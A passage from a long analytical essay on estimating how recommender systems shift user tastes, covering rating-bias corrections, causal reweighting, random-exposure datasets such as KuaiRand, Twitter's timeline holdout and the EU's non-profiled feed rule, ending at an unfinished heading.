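This kind of contamination occurs only on sites that both display predictions and collect ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues also discuss a different problem, which affects records of clicks and viewing time. A recommender determines which items people come across, so the data contain many reactions to the items it recommended and few to others. Some corrections are meant to repair the recorded values, and others to compensate for how the items were selected.

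### Two users with the same five stars

In 2026, Maria and Tom each give a commentary video five stars on a site that accepts only whole stars. Maria's own opinion is about 4.3, which she would round down to four, but the site shows her a predicted rating of 5. That pulls her opinion up to about 4.5, and she rounds up to five. Tom sees no prediction. He would have given the video three stars in 2021, but five years of recommended commentary have changed his taste, and he now thinks it deserves five. Suppose that without the recommender he would still give it three.

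| | Recorded rating | Opinion today, in whole stars | Opinion without the old recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Tom | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Changing Maria's record to four would correct an error about her. Tom's record is already accurate, so changing it to three would misstate his present taste, even though estimating a baseline free of the old recommender's influence requires using three.

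The site could separate the two cases by asking both users to rate the video again without showing them a prediction. People in the film experiment mostly repeated their ratings under those conditions, so a drop from five to four would suggest that the displayed prediction had raised the first rating. This test resembles Kanwal and Tran's proposal to compare choices in one fixed situation. It would identify Maria's error, but Tom would give five stars again whether the site had changed his taste or it had changed for reasons of his own.

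The test also assumes that the nudge wears off. If Maria remembers the video as better than she found it, or watches more commentary because the site recommends more of it after her five-star rating, her taste may change to match her rating. She would then be in Tom's position. We don't know how often this happens, because the rating experiments did not follow people over time.

### Adjusting for the number on display

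The most direct correction is to subtract the effect of the displayed prediction from the rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), from the same research group, describes an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased. The paper calls this approach "very problematic", most likely because the effect differs so much between users and items.

The right correction for a rating depends on how strongly the prediction influenced the person who gave it. Suppose someone sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives a rating of 4. Their own opinion was 4 if the prediction had no influence, about 3.7 if it pulled them 35% of the way from their opinion to the number shown, and about 2.8 if it pulled them 70% of the way. An analyst cannot tell which of these to use from the average effect in the joke experiment, and a wrong choice may leave the rating further from the person's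 own opinion than it was before.

An analyst could estimate how strongly displayed predictions pull each user's ratings toward them. This requires a record of the predictions each user saw, and ratings given either with and without predictions or with predictions altered at random. Few sites are likely to have deliberately shown false predictions for years.

The 2014 paper had more success with interface changes that reduce the influence of predictions while people are rating. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that graphical displays of a prediction reduced the bias more than numerical ones. Such changes make new ratings less biased, which prevents some false drift in future records. They can't correct ratings from 2021, and even a display that removed this bias entirely would still record Tom's five stars.

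### Separating true ratings from feedback

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016) try to recover the ratings that users would have given without the recommender system. They use only a single table of ratings, with no dates and no record of what the system recommended.

The table has a row for each user and a column for each item. Their model treats the observed ratings as true ratings plus the recommender's contribution:

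$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + H \odot (R_{\text{obs}}\,S).$$

$S$ records how similar each pair of items is, based on how users rated them. Multiplying $R_{\text{obs}}$ by $S$ predicts a user's rating of one item from their ratings of similar items, as many recommenders do. $H$ marks where a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Because $R_{\text{obs}}$ appears on both sides of the equation, recommendations that people accepted earlier influence later ones.

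Nobody knows $H$, and without further assumptions any rating could be either true or induced. Sinha and colleagues make the problem solvable with five assumptions:

1. Feedback works only through the observed ratings and the similarity between items, as in the equation.
2. A probability can stand in for $H$, so the model describes average behaviour and not who followed which recommendation.
3. The recommender hardly changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings. The analyst can therefore subtract users' averages and rescale the items.
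4. Successive rounds of feedback shrink in a regular way, with weights $\alpha$, $\alpha^2$, $\alpha^3$ and so on, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
5. These effects are small enough for their sum to stay finite.

After centring and rescaling, the model becomes

$$\hat R_{\text{obs}} = \hat R_{\text{true}}\left(I + \alpha\,\hat R_{\text{true}}^{\top}\hat R_{\text{true}} + \alpha^2(\hat R_{\text{true}}^{\top}\hat R_{\text{true}})^2 + \dots\right),$$

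where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. The next step is a singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table into separate patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like several war films. Each pattern has a strength, $\sigma$. Under the model, feedback leaves the patterns alone but changes their strengths:

$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}.$$

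If $\alpha = 1$, a pattern with a true strength of 0.2 appears in the data at 0.21, while one with a true strength of 0.8 appears at 2.22. The recommender has exaggerated the tastes that many people already shared. The method solves the equation for $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and rebuilds the table with the reduced strengths.

Sinha and colleagues plot the recovered ratings for each item against the observed ones to decide which ratings the recommender affected. Without feedback, the points should lie close to a straight line. They fit the line with a method that tolerates outliers, then rotate and rescale the plot. If $a$ is a rating's sideways distance from the line and $b$ its position along the line, the rating's score is $\sqrt{a^2-b^2}$, or zero if $b$ is larger than $a$. A higher score means the rating is more likely to have come from a recommendation. A dataset's score is the share of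 its ratings that score above zero.

The researchers first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 100 items. A simulated recommender filled in the table over ten rounds, so they knew which ratings it had produced. The method identified these ratings well, and its overall score rose in line with the true effect. However, the simulated users had fixed tastes, and the recommender worked by item similarity, much as the method assumes.

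The real datasets produced these scores:

| Dataset | Number of items | Share of ratings flagged | Feedback, according to Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes (two versions) | 100 and 140 | 4.9% and 3.9% | No recommender |
| MusicLab, no download counts | 48 | 10.7% | No visible popularity |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | 48 | 15.1% | Visible popularity |
| Fine Foods | 5,015 | 12.1% | Not known |
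| BeerAdvocate | 9,146 | 22.2% | Not known |
| Netflix | 16,795 | 26.6% | Recommender running |
| MovieLens-100K | 603 | 28.3% | Recommender running |
| MovieLens-10M | 7,259 | 38.2% | Recommender running |

The MusicLab comparison is the most informative because its two datasets have the same number of songs and similar numbers of people, but listeners in only one of them saw how often others had downloaded each song. The score was higher in that dataset. But the method also flagged more than a tenth of the ratings in the other dataset, so a flag on any single rating is weak evidence of influence.

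The Jester data may not be as free of recommendations as the table suggests. Sinha and colleagues treat the data as recommendation-free, but Adomavicius and colleagues, who used Jester's jokes in their third experiment, describe it as an online joke recommender. Jester's low scores might be due more to its small stock of jokes, many of which each visitor rated, than to the absence of a recommender.

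The other results can't be checked against a known true answer. Sinha and colleagues attribute the rising MovieLens scores to influence that built up over time, but the larger versions also contain many more users and films. They were surprised that beer and wine sites scored higher than the food site, and suggest that shared features such as a wine's age might explain it. If so, the score reflects tastes that people share for their own reasons as well as the effect of recommendations. For the correction, Sinha and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for every real dataset, and the formula then reduces strong patterns whether or not a recommender caused them.

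They also checked whether scores within the Netflix data matched what one might expect. Of 40 television series with at least two seasons, 31 had a higher score for the first season than for the second. This makes sense if people discover a series through a recommendation and then continue by themselves. But by the same reasoning, a person's ratings of later seasons count as true even if a recommendation led to all of them.

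Netflix as a whole scored lower than MovieLens, which Sinha and colleagues read as a sign that Netflix's recommendations matched users' true tastes better. It could also mean that users' tastes had adapted to the recommendations. The model offers no way to distinguish these explanations because it keeps true ratings fixed through every round of feedback.

For the same reason, the method can't distinguish Maria from Tom if they have given the same ratings to every item. Their rows in the table are then identical, so the method assigns them identical "true" ratings and flags either both of their five-star ratings or neither.

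The recovered table could at best make a natural-drift baseline more accurate by reducing starting-state error that comes from ratings the system induced without changing the person. It can't reduce dynamics error, because a single undated table contains no information about how taste develops. The definition of true ratings also includes outside influences such as advertisements and friends, so if the old recommender shaped what friends watch and praise, this surroundings error remains in the "true" table. Five years of strong steering also conflicts with the assumptions about the size of the recommender's effect, which Sinha and colleagues say fit either a short period or a recommender whose influence is secondary to users' own tastes.

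### Reweighting what the recommender chose to show

The choice of items needs a different correction. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes one that keeps every recorded rating unchanged but adjusts how much weight each gets when a site trains its next model.

They unroll the feedback loop into a causal graph over time. At each step, the system makes recommendations, users rate the items, and the system uses both to estimate what users like. It then uses this estimate to choose the next recommendations. Users' real preferences, which nobody observes, have an arrow to the ratings at every step.

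In this graph, earlier ratings affect later recommendations only through the system's own estimate. An analyst can therefore remove the effect of the loop by adjusting for that estimate, which the site has on file. In the simplest version, the model's parameters $\Theta$ maximize

$$\sum_{s}\;\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{shown at}\ s}\frac{1}{P(\text{show } i \text{ to } u \mid \hat\Theta_{s-1})}\,\log P_\Theta(R_{s,ui}).$$

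$R_{s,ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$ at step $s$, and $\hat\Theta_{s-1}$ is the estimate the system had when it chose what to show. The logarithm measures how well the model predicts the rating, and the fraction gives more weight to items the system was unlikely to show.

Suppose a site showed the woodworker commentary with a probability of 0.9 and woodworking with a probability of 0.1. Out of 100 ratings, about 90 would be for commentary and 10 for woodworking. Each commentary rating gets a weight of about 1.1 and each woodworking rating a weight of 10, so the weights in each group add up to about 100. The new model then learns as if the site had shown equal amounts of each.

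This requires overlap, since no weight can make up for an item that the system never showed. It also doesn't cover videos that users find on their own, because in the graph people rate only what the system recommends. If the woodworker searches for commentary after talking with a friend and rates a video, the site's probabilities do not describe how that rating arose.

Many sites never recommend the same item to the same person twice, which breaks the overlap condition once an item has been recommended. Krauth and colleagues handle this by using data from other time steps. They assume that each item had some chance of being recommended to each user at some point, that recommending an item to one user does not affect other ratings at the same step, and that the rating a user would give an item if shown it follows the same distribution at every step.

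The method was tested only in simulations, where its predictions could be compared with ratings for randomly chosen items. In two environments, with ten runs each, the reweighted model predicted these ratings better than an uncorrected one. A model trained on ratings of random items usually did better still. The correction made recommendations less alike across users in one environment but more alike in the other.

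A further test used 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, with one item per user at each step. The mean squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with an earlier method designed for feedback loops, and 1.82 with the new weights, about 9% lower than without correction. The simulated system favoured 100 items for each user, but it gave every other item the user had not yet seen a tenth of the probability of a favoured item. An engagement-driven feed may give some kinds of content almost no chance of appearing.

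One of the first two environments also shows how contamination spreads into tests. It took its users' "true" preferences from a model fitted to the MovieLens-100K ratings, and the method of Sinha and colleagues flags 28% of those ratings as influenced by a recommender. This does not invalidate the comparison, since a simulation can treat any fixed preferences as the truth, but the environment provides no evidence about what people would have liked without recommenders.

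Reweighting doesn't correct Maria's inflated rating, which still counts as five stars. It fails differently for Tom. If he gave similar commentary three stars in 2021 and five in 2026, a model that assumes constant preferences would combine the ratings and might estimate about four, which would be wrong for both years.

Krauth and colleagues note that the fixed model can be replaced with one in which preferences vary over time, but they do not test this version. It could track Tom's change from three stars to five and so avoid the false average. But its graph has no arrow from recommendations to preferences, so his preferences can change only with time. His whole change would therefore count as natural drift in a baseline taken from such a model.

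To reduce dynamics error, an analyst would have to add that arrow and apply the weights to changes in taste over a sequence of recommendations. The weights multiply at each step. If the old system had a one-in-ten chance of showing Tom woodworking each time, a run of five woodworking videos would get a weight of 100,000, and a handful of users with unusual histories would determine the result. Even with enough of these users, the correction would estimate how people who had already spent years with the system respond to different content. To recover Tom's three stars from 2021, the analyst would still need a record made before his taste changed.

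## Baselines from randomly chosen content

Reweighting can't recover the effect of content that the old system almost never showed. A platform can fill this gap in future records by choosing some content at random, regardless of what it predicts the user will like.

When a video is picked at random, the choice doesn't depend on a user's tastes or on a recent election. Users shown commentary will therefore resemble, on average, users shown cooking, and any later difference between them beyond chance must come from the videos. With enough random picks, an analyst could reject the no-effect model from the commentary example.

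How much this reveals about natural drift depends on how much of each person's viewing the lottery decides, and for how long.

### From one random video to a random feed

The easiest method is to replace single items inside an ordinary feed, but one video has little effect on anyone's taste. In the commentary example, a feed full of commentary has $s = 1$. If a user watches 100 videos in a step and the site swaps one of them for a neutral video, $s$ falls to 0.99 and the user's taste at the next step is 0.002 lower. A completely neutral feed would lower it by 0.2. If measured tastes have a standard deviation of 0.2, an analyst would need about 80,000 users in each group for the effect of the single video to be twice its standard error, but only eight in each group for the neutral feed.

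If a user clicks on a random video in an ordinary feed, the recommender may follow up with more videos like it, and the user's taste a month later will reflect those too. The measured change in taste is a fair estimate of what one extra video does on a site with that recommender, but a natural-drift baseline requires the video's effect on a site without a recommender. The site can limit the problem by excluding clicks on random videos from the data the recommender uses.

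Filling the whole feed at random for a few days or weeks gives a much stronger contrast, but shows only the start of a slow change. Suppose a random feed halves the gap between a user's taste and its natural level every four months. About 9% of the gap would close in 17 days, about 41% in three months, and about 88% in a year. In a 17-day study, it would also be hard to tell a taste that is slowly returning to its natural level from one that has shifted slightly and settled.

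If a site instead gives people a random feed for months, starting the day they join, an analyst can observe the random-exposure baseline directly rather than simulate it with a dynamics model, at least for people like those in the study.

### What the public datasets contain

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest public dataset with random videos in a working feed. The data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that had more than 300 million daily users at the time. Each time the recommender produced a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that the system would replace one of them with a random video from a pool of 7,583. The company keeps that probability secret for commercial reasons. The replacements ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022 without users' knowledge.

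The published data cover 27,285 users and include 1,186,059 random exposures, or about 43 per user. These users also received 322 million ordinary recommendations over 31 days, including the two weeks before random videos were introduced. Random videos make up about 0.4% of all recorded exposures, or about 0.7% of those after their introduction if users watched at a steady rate.

These were established, unusually active users. The researchers started with more than 200,000 people and removed anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos. People who quit the app after a few days are probably missing, which matters if the old feed affected them differently than those who stayed.

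Yahoo! R3 is a dataset of song ratings. It contains 311,704 ratings from ordinary use and the results of a survey in which 5,400 people each rated ten songs drawn at random from 1,000, so ratings of random songs make up about 15% of the total. The participants were users of LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's radio service, so they already had a history with the platform (Marlin, 2012). The ratings have no dates, and nobody checked whether hearing a random song changed what a person liked later.

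*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) presents seven days of recommendations recorded in November 2019 at ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop. Each time a user saw the recommendation box, the shop chose its three items either at random or with a learning algorithm that favoured items likely to attract clicks. About 10% of the 26.7 million records come from the random policy. The published data include the probability of showing each item at each position, which analysts need for reweighting. They don't include user identifiers, so analysts can't tell whether two records belong to the same person.

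| Dataset | What the platform randomized | Follow-up | Random share | Earlier history with the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | Single videos in an ordinary feed | 31 days, 17 with random videos | About 0.4% of exposures | Yes, with two weeks on record |
| Yahoo! R3 | Ten songs per person in a survey | None | About 15% of ratings | Yes |
| Open Bandit | A box of three items, one view at a time | None per person, though collection lasted seven days | About 10% of records | Records include past clicks |

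Researchers still rely on these older datasets. *ConAlign* (2026) tests a recommendation method on KuaiRand, Yahoo! R3 and Coat, a small dataset in which 290 people each rated 16 random items. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) says that only Coat, Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRec provide unbiased test data, which overlooks KuaiRand. A brief search found no random-exposure datasets released in 2025 or 2026, though some may exist.

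### Which errors these data can reduce

Random videos provide overlap, so they can reduce dynamics error. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared random and ordinary exposures in KuaiRand for the same 12,472 users. Random insertion showed these users 7,274 videos from the pool, including 1,788 that the ordinary recommendations in the comparison never showed to any of them. An analyst with only those recommendations would have had to guess how these users would react to about a quarter of the videos.

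The comparison also shows how much ordinary records can exaggerate people's interest. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of each video that a user watched, capped at 100%. Across the 5,486 videos in both sets of records, the average share was 33.6% for ordinary recommendations and 13.3% for random insertions.

About 27% of the gap, measured category by category, arose because the ordinary feed showed some of these videos more often than others. The rest was a difference in how much of the same videos people watched. Part of that difference presumably arose because the recommender chose a suitable audience for each video, but this wasn't a matched experiment. The same user might have seen one video at random and a different one through the recommender, at another time of day and in another position on the list.

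A small amount of random exposure was enough to correct much of this exaggeration. Zhang and colleagues used the first nine days to estimate a separate correction for each of 38 categories, then applied these corrections to the last eight. The average error in a category's watch share fell from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. This is encouraging for estimates of what users currently like, but 17 days is a short time for measuring how those likes change with the feed. The gap between random and ordinary exposures showed no clear change from the early period to the late one, though slow drift would also look like this at first.

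Carroll and colleagues expect real users' preferences to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users' preferences do, partly because content affects people's beliefs about the world. They warn that their method might then need a much larger and more varied dataset. Forty-three random videos among thousands of ordinary ones are unlikely to be enough.

All three datasets still have starting-state error. Tom's taste had changed before the experiment began, so in 2026 he would still give a random commentary video five stars. A long random feed might eventually bring his rating back to the three stars he would have given in 2021, but only if the change in his taste is reversible.

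Showing users random videos also doesn't remove the error that comes from their surroundings. More than 99% of what KuaiRand's users saw still came from the ordinary recommender, and the random videos came from a catalogue that creators had built while that recommender determined who got an audience.

### Equal chances for videos or for topics

The designer of a random feed still has to decide what gets an equal chance of being shown. This choice made no difference in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, because the available content was spread evenly. It could matter with a real catalogue, which may be heavily tilted towards one topic.

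Suppose 80% of the videos on the woodworker's site are political commentary, and woodworking, cooking, football and music make up 5% each. If the feed picks each video with equal probability, 80% of it is commentary, so $s = 0.8$. If it first picks a topic with equal probability and then a video on that topic, 20% is commentary, so $s = 0.2$. By the formula in the commentary example, users settle at 0.533 under the first feed and at 0.133 under the second.

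The choice can reverse a drift penalty. The table shows how far users' settled tastes under three policies would be from each baseline.

| Policy | Where users settle | Distance if videos have equal chances | Distance if topics have equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recommender, all commentary | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| Half commentary | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No commentary | 0 | 0.533 | 0.133 |

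The old recommender has the lowest penalty of the three if the random feed gives every video an equal chance, and the highest if it gives every topic an equal chance. More data can't settle which baseline is right, because each correctly predicts what would happen under its own kind of random feed.

Giving every video an equal chance treats the catalogue as natural, even if it is 80% commentary because the old recommender rewarded creators for making commentary. Giving every topic an equal chance reduces the old recommender's influence but makes the baseline depend on how the site divides videos into topics. If the site splits commentary into elections, foreign affairs, economics and scandals, commentary makes up four of the eight topics and half of the feed, and users settle at 0.333. Each video also needs a topic label, and labels can't be assumed to have been checked. KuaiRand's categories,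 for example, are a model's predictions that nobody checked by hand.

Experimental evidence suggests that creators respond to recommenders. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared two recommenders on a short-video platform with billions of users. One was the platform's ordinary recommender, and the other reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Each was assigned a separate group of creators. Under the second recommender, 58.5% more videos went on to collect over 1,000 positive interactions within seven days, counted after the extra promotion had ended. The gap kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in that group making more videos that could find an audience.

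The experiment can't show what creators would have made if the old system had never existed, whichever way the videos are drawn.

### When experimental groups share training data

Even in a well-randomized study, one group's data can affect what the other group sees. Suppose half of a site's new users get a random feed, the other half get the ordinary recommender, and the recommender retrains every night on everyone's clicks. The random group's clicks provide data on videos the recommender would otherwise never have shown, so the recommender's users get a different feed than they would have if the whole site had used it.

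*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes symbiosis bias, which occurs when the measured performance of one algorithm depends on training data that a competing algorithm generated. In the paper's simulations of 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, pooled data exaggerated how often users took up recommendations by nearly ten times in the worst cases. The bias often benefits one algorithm much more than the other.

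A completely random feed doesn't depend on clicks, so this leak can't alter it. But the leak can alter the ordinary group and so distort the comparison between the two groups, which the analyst needs to measure the old recommender's influence. The leak can also affect the baseline if only part of the feed is random, or if the site picks topics at random but uses a trained model to rank videos within each topic.

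Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies. A data-diverted experiment trains each algorithm only on data from its own group. A user-corpus co-diverted experiment also divides the content, so each group sees only its own items. A cluster-randomized experiment assigns whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm, so people whose data affect each other's recommendations are mostly in the same group.

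Their model shows why none of these is a complete solution. Suppose that if everyone used the ordinary recommender, learning from similar users would add 4 points to each person's engagement. Suppose also that data from a random feed would add 6 if they replaced all of those data, because they cover more of the catalogue. With half the users in each group, the ordinary recommender gains the following amounts:

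| Design | Gain from training data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the ordinary recommender | 4 | 0 |
| Two groups with pooled data | 5 | +1 |
| Two groups with separate data | 2 | −2 |
| Clusters containing 80% of the useful links between users | 4.2 | +0.2 |

Separating the data removes the leak but leaves the ordinary recommender with half as much data to learn from, which in this example causes a larger error than the leak did. Clusters do well here only because they capture most of the links. Dividing the content adds another error, because the ordinary recommender has fewer items to search for a good match. A random feed is affected much less, since a random half of the catalogue contains about the same mix as the whole.

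In the simulations where Brennan and colleagues report detailed comparisons, all three remedies reduced the bias. Dividing both users and content worked best. Clustering worked worst and its estimates were less precise, but it didn't introduce a new error from having less data or fewer items.

Brennan and colleagues also looked for the leak on a large commercial recommender, in an experiment that promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Among the other countries, engagement with recent content rose more in those whose users watched much of the same content as users in the countries with the promotion. This suggests that data from the countries with the promotion had affected recommendations elsewhere. They caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof.

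Su and colleagues show how a platform can divide users and content in practice. They assigned 5% of the users and 5% of the content to each group, and kept each creator's videos in one group so that the creator's success couldn't spread to another. The equal percentages matter because, if 5% of users had explored the whole catalogue, each video would have received too little extra attention for the catalogue to change.

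In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained one model on data from the ordinary system and another on data from a system that explored more, then used the same system to serve recommendations from both. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the more varied data, and the advantage grew over three months. If a site pools its data, data from the random group could therefore improve the ordinary group's recommendations, which would distort the comparison more as the study went on.

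### What random content costs

The Open Bandit data directly measure how many clicks are lost by recommending items at random. Across all items in ZOZOTOWN's experiment, users clicked on 0.35% of random recommendations and 0.50% of those chosen by the learning algorithm, a loss of 30%. The loss was about a quarter for men's and women's items separately. The algorithm had at most 80 fashion items to choose from, and the loss could be much larger on a site with millions of videos.

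In the KuaiRand comparison by Zhang and colleagues, people watched about 60% less of a random video than of an ordinary recommendation. If 0.7% of the videos each person saw were random, the average amount watched per video would fall by only about 0.4%. This helps explain why platforms that randomize may prefer to insert single random videos into an ordinary feed. In an entirely random feed, the average would fall by 60% if people reacted to each video as they do to a single inserted one, but many would probably leave.

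The benefits of less drastic exploration can outweigh its short-term losses. Su and colleagues note that showing uncertain content often reduces engagement in the short term, but when they built uncertainty into their ranking system, the number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks. That system still favoured videos it predicted people would like, so the result provides little evidence about how much harm random feeds would do. When they removed a random part of the catalogue for some users, the number of satisfied users fell, and the loss grew over four weeks, so dividing the content between experimental groups can also reduce satisfaction.

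None of these studies gave people an entirely random feed for months. How many users would tolerate one is unknown.

### A study that could supply a baseline

A random-exposure study that could support a drift baseline would need features that are now spread across different datasets, as well as some that no existing dataset has.

1. **New users.** The site would assign people at random when they join, before they see any recommendations, and record their tastes first. It would also ask about other platforms, since few adults in 2026 have never used a recommender. A parallel group of established users could show how quickly older influence fades, but their course shouldn't serve as the baseline.

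2. **Several feeds.** One group would get the ordinary recommender, one a feed with equal chances for every video, and one a feed with equal chances for every topic. Further groups with feeds that are one-quarter and one-half random would show whether the effect of content follows a straight line. The random feeds would have to include autoplay, notifications and suggested accounts, or the old recommender would return through those.

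3. **A year or more.** The study should continue until tastes in the random groups have stopped changing by more than the measurement error. If the gap halves every four months, that takes at least a year, and a fixed end date chosen in advance might come too early.

4. **A common test of taste.** Every few weeks, all groups would see the same list of videos in the same order, with no predicted ratings. The site would keep the answers out of its training data.

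5. **Complete records.** Each record needs a user identifier, a time, every item on the slate in order, and the probability of showing it. KuaiRand lacks the positions and the replaced videos, and Open Bandit lacks the identifiers.

6. **People who leave.** Suppose 60% of the random group quit with an average taste for commentary of 0.1, while those who stay average 0.4. The average for the whole group is 0.22, but an analyst who looked only at active users would report 0.4. The researchers therefore have to survey people after they leave and analyse everyone in the group to which they were first assigned. Participants should agree in advance to accept any of the feeds, because people who volunteer specifically for a random feed are probably unusual.

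7. **Separate training data and content.** The ordinary group's recommender shouldn't train on clicks from the random groups. To limit the loss of data, the site could assign whole countries or other clusters of similar users, or give the ordinary group's recommender a fixed amount of data from users outside the study. Assigning creators along with users would also reveal how the catalogue changes when random exposure decides who gets an audience.

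8. **Enough people for individual baselines.** If measured tastes have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two groups takes about 6,300 people in each, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. A drift penalty needs a baseline for each user, so the study would have to estimate separate courses for people with different starting tastes. With 20 types of starting taste, each group needs about 125,000 people, and more if many can't be reached after they leave. Assigning whole clusters would raise the number again, because people in the same cluster tend to change together.

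## Baselines from unexposed users and older records

A year-long study of random feeds would need to collect new data, but some people have already gone without a personalized feed for years, and some records predate the recommender that later shaped their platform. Both are worth finding because switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the opinions of long-time X users, so studying such users may not reveal how it had already changed them. But few people are completely free of a recommender's influence. A group's usefulness depends on who belongs to it, how long they went without the recommender, and how much it influenced them indirectly.

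### Accounts that Twitter held back

Twitter's home timeline was originally chronological and included reposts by followed accounts. When Twitter began ranking the timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old version. These accounts formed a holdout group, a set of users a company keeps off a system for a long time to compare with other users. Another random 4% served as the comparison group and got the ranked timeline, like almost everyone else.

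*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomly chosen holdout group of accounts that Twitter kept without a ranked timeline. Twitter assigned existing accounts in June 2016 and new accounts when they were opened, and each assignment lasted as long as the account did. By the time of the study, from April to August 2020, the oldest members of the holdout had gone nearly four years without a ranked timeline. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

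This design avoids two weaknesses of the 2023 experiment on X, because its users did not choose their starting timeline and nobody in its holdout had previously used the ranked timeline on that account. For accounts opened after June 2016, the comparison starts on their first day, so ranking on the home timeline can't have caused a starting-state error.

Huszár and colleagues compared the share of users that politicians' posts reached in the ranked-timeline group and in the holdout. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. If a party's posts reach 30 of every 1,000 users with the ranked timeline and 10 of every 1,000 in the holdout, the amplification is 200%.

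The researchers studied 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference. When they calculated amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be right, because politicians in the same party may reach many of the same people.

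These figures describe what people saw, not how their preferences changed. They also don't measure how much political content each person saw, since a user who saw one of a party's posts that day counts the same as a user who saw fifty. Twitter could have measured changes in preferences by comparing the accounts each group came to follow, or by showing both groups the same list of posts and recording which they liked. The study reports neither comparison.

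### How the ranked timeline reached the holdout

The holdout applied only to the home timeline. Its members still received personalized search results, trends, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. A holdout user could therefore be following accounts that another Twitter algorithm had recommended.

The ranking algorithm also affected holdout users through the people they followed. If the algorithm showed a stranger's commentary post to someone with the ranked timeline, and that person reposted it, the post would appear in the timelines of any followers in the holdout, with no sign of how the reposter had found it. About 99% of accounts were outside the holdout, so nearly everyone a holdout user followed could pass on posts in this way. As in the shorter feed experiments, holdout users also read posts that people had written with the algorithm in mind.

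In the commentary example, suppose the ranked feed has $s = 1$ and a feed in a world without the recommender would have $s = 0$. If a quarter of the posts in the holdout's timeline are commentary that arrived because of other people's ranked feeds, the holdout has $s = 0.25$ and its users settle at about 0.167. Comparing them with ordinary users, who settle at 0.667, gives an effect of 0.5. The true effect is 0.667, so the comparison wrongly counts a quarter of it as natural drift. Huszár and colleagues likewise expect their figures to underestimate the effects of personalization.

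Holding back whole communities of people who follow one another would reduce this bias, because fewer reposts would come from users with ranked timelines.

Twitter excluded the holdout's data when training its ranking models, which prevented leakage through pooled training data. However, it used holdout data to evaluate the models' predictions and used differences between the groups to improve the ranking. The comparison group therefore experienced a series of algorithms, some of which depended on earlier results from the same experiment. A difference in tastes after four years would be their combined effect.

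### People who choose a non-personalized feed

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. The rule covers services designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

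The law doesn't specify what the feed should contain instead. A platform might offer a chronological feed or show whatever is most popular in the country. A popularity list passes on the recommender's influence quite directly, because many of a popular video's views came from people the recommender had shown it to. Someone who chose the popularity feed on their first day would have no profile but would still see what the recommender had promoted to others.

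Enforcement affects a baseline by changing how long people stay on the feed they chose. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach and to keep a user's choice when they reopened the app. The order came in interim proceedings brought by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The European Commission's proceedings against the shopping platform Temu, opened in October 2024, also cover the duty to provide such an option.

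If an app keeps returning people to the personalized feed, someone who chose the alternative in January may have seen little of it by June. According to Huszár and colleagues, users of Twitter's phone apps in 2020 could choose to see the latest posts first, but the apps switched back to the ranked timeline after a period of inactivity. To measure how long users were unexposed, an analyst therefore needs a record of the feed used in each session, not just the date they changed the setting.

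How many people choose such a feed probably depends on how easy it is to find. The share of chronological users in the 2023 experiment on X isn't an estimate of take-up in the EU, because the participants were fairly regular users in the US. Platforms could provide EU figures by reporting how much time people spend viewing each feed.

Self-selection, which also complicated the experiment on X, is a larger problem than low take-up. People who dislike commentary may be more likely to leave a personalized feed full of it, and adjusting for age and education wouldn't correct for that.

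A platform could learn more by randomly varying how prominently it displays the choice. If 15% of new users choose the non-personalized feed when the button is prominent and 5% do when it isn't, prominence leads an additional 10% to choose it. If the average taste for commentary is 0.02 lower in the group with the prominent button, the non-personalized feed lowered that taste by an average of 0.2 among those additional users (0.02/0.10). This calculation assumes that the button's prominence affects taste only by changing which feed people use, and that it doesn't make anyone less likely to choose the non-personalized feed. It gives no estimate for people who would never choose that feed.

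### A chronological feed has its own selection

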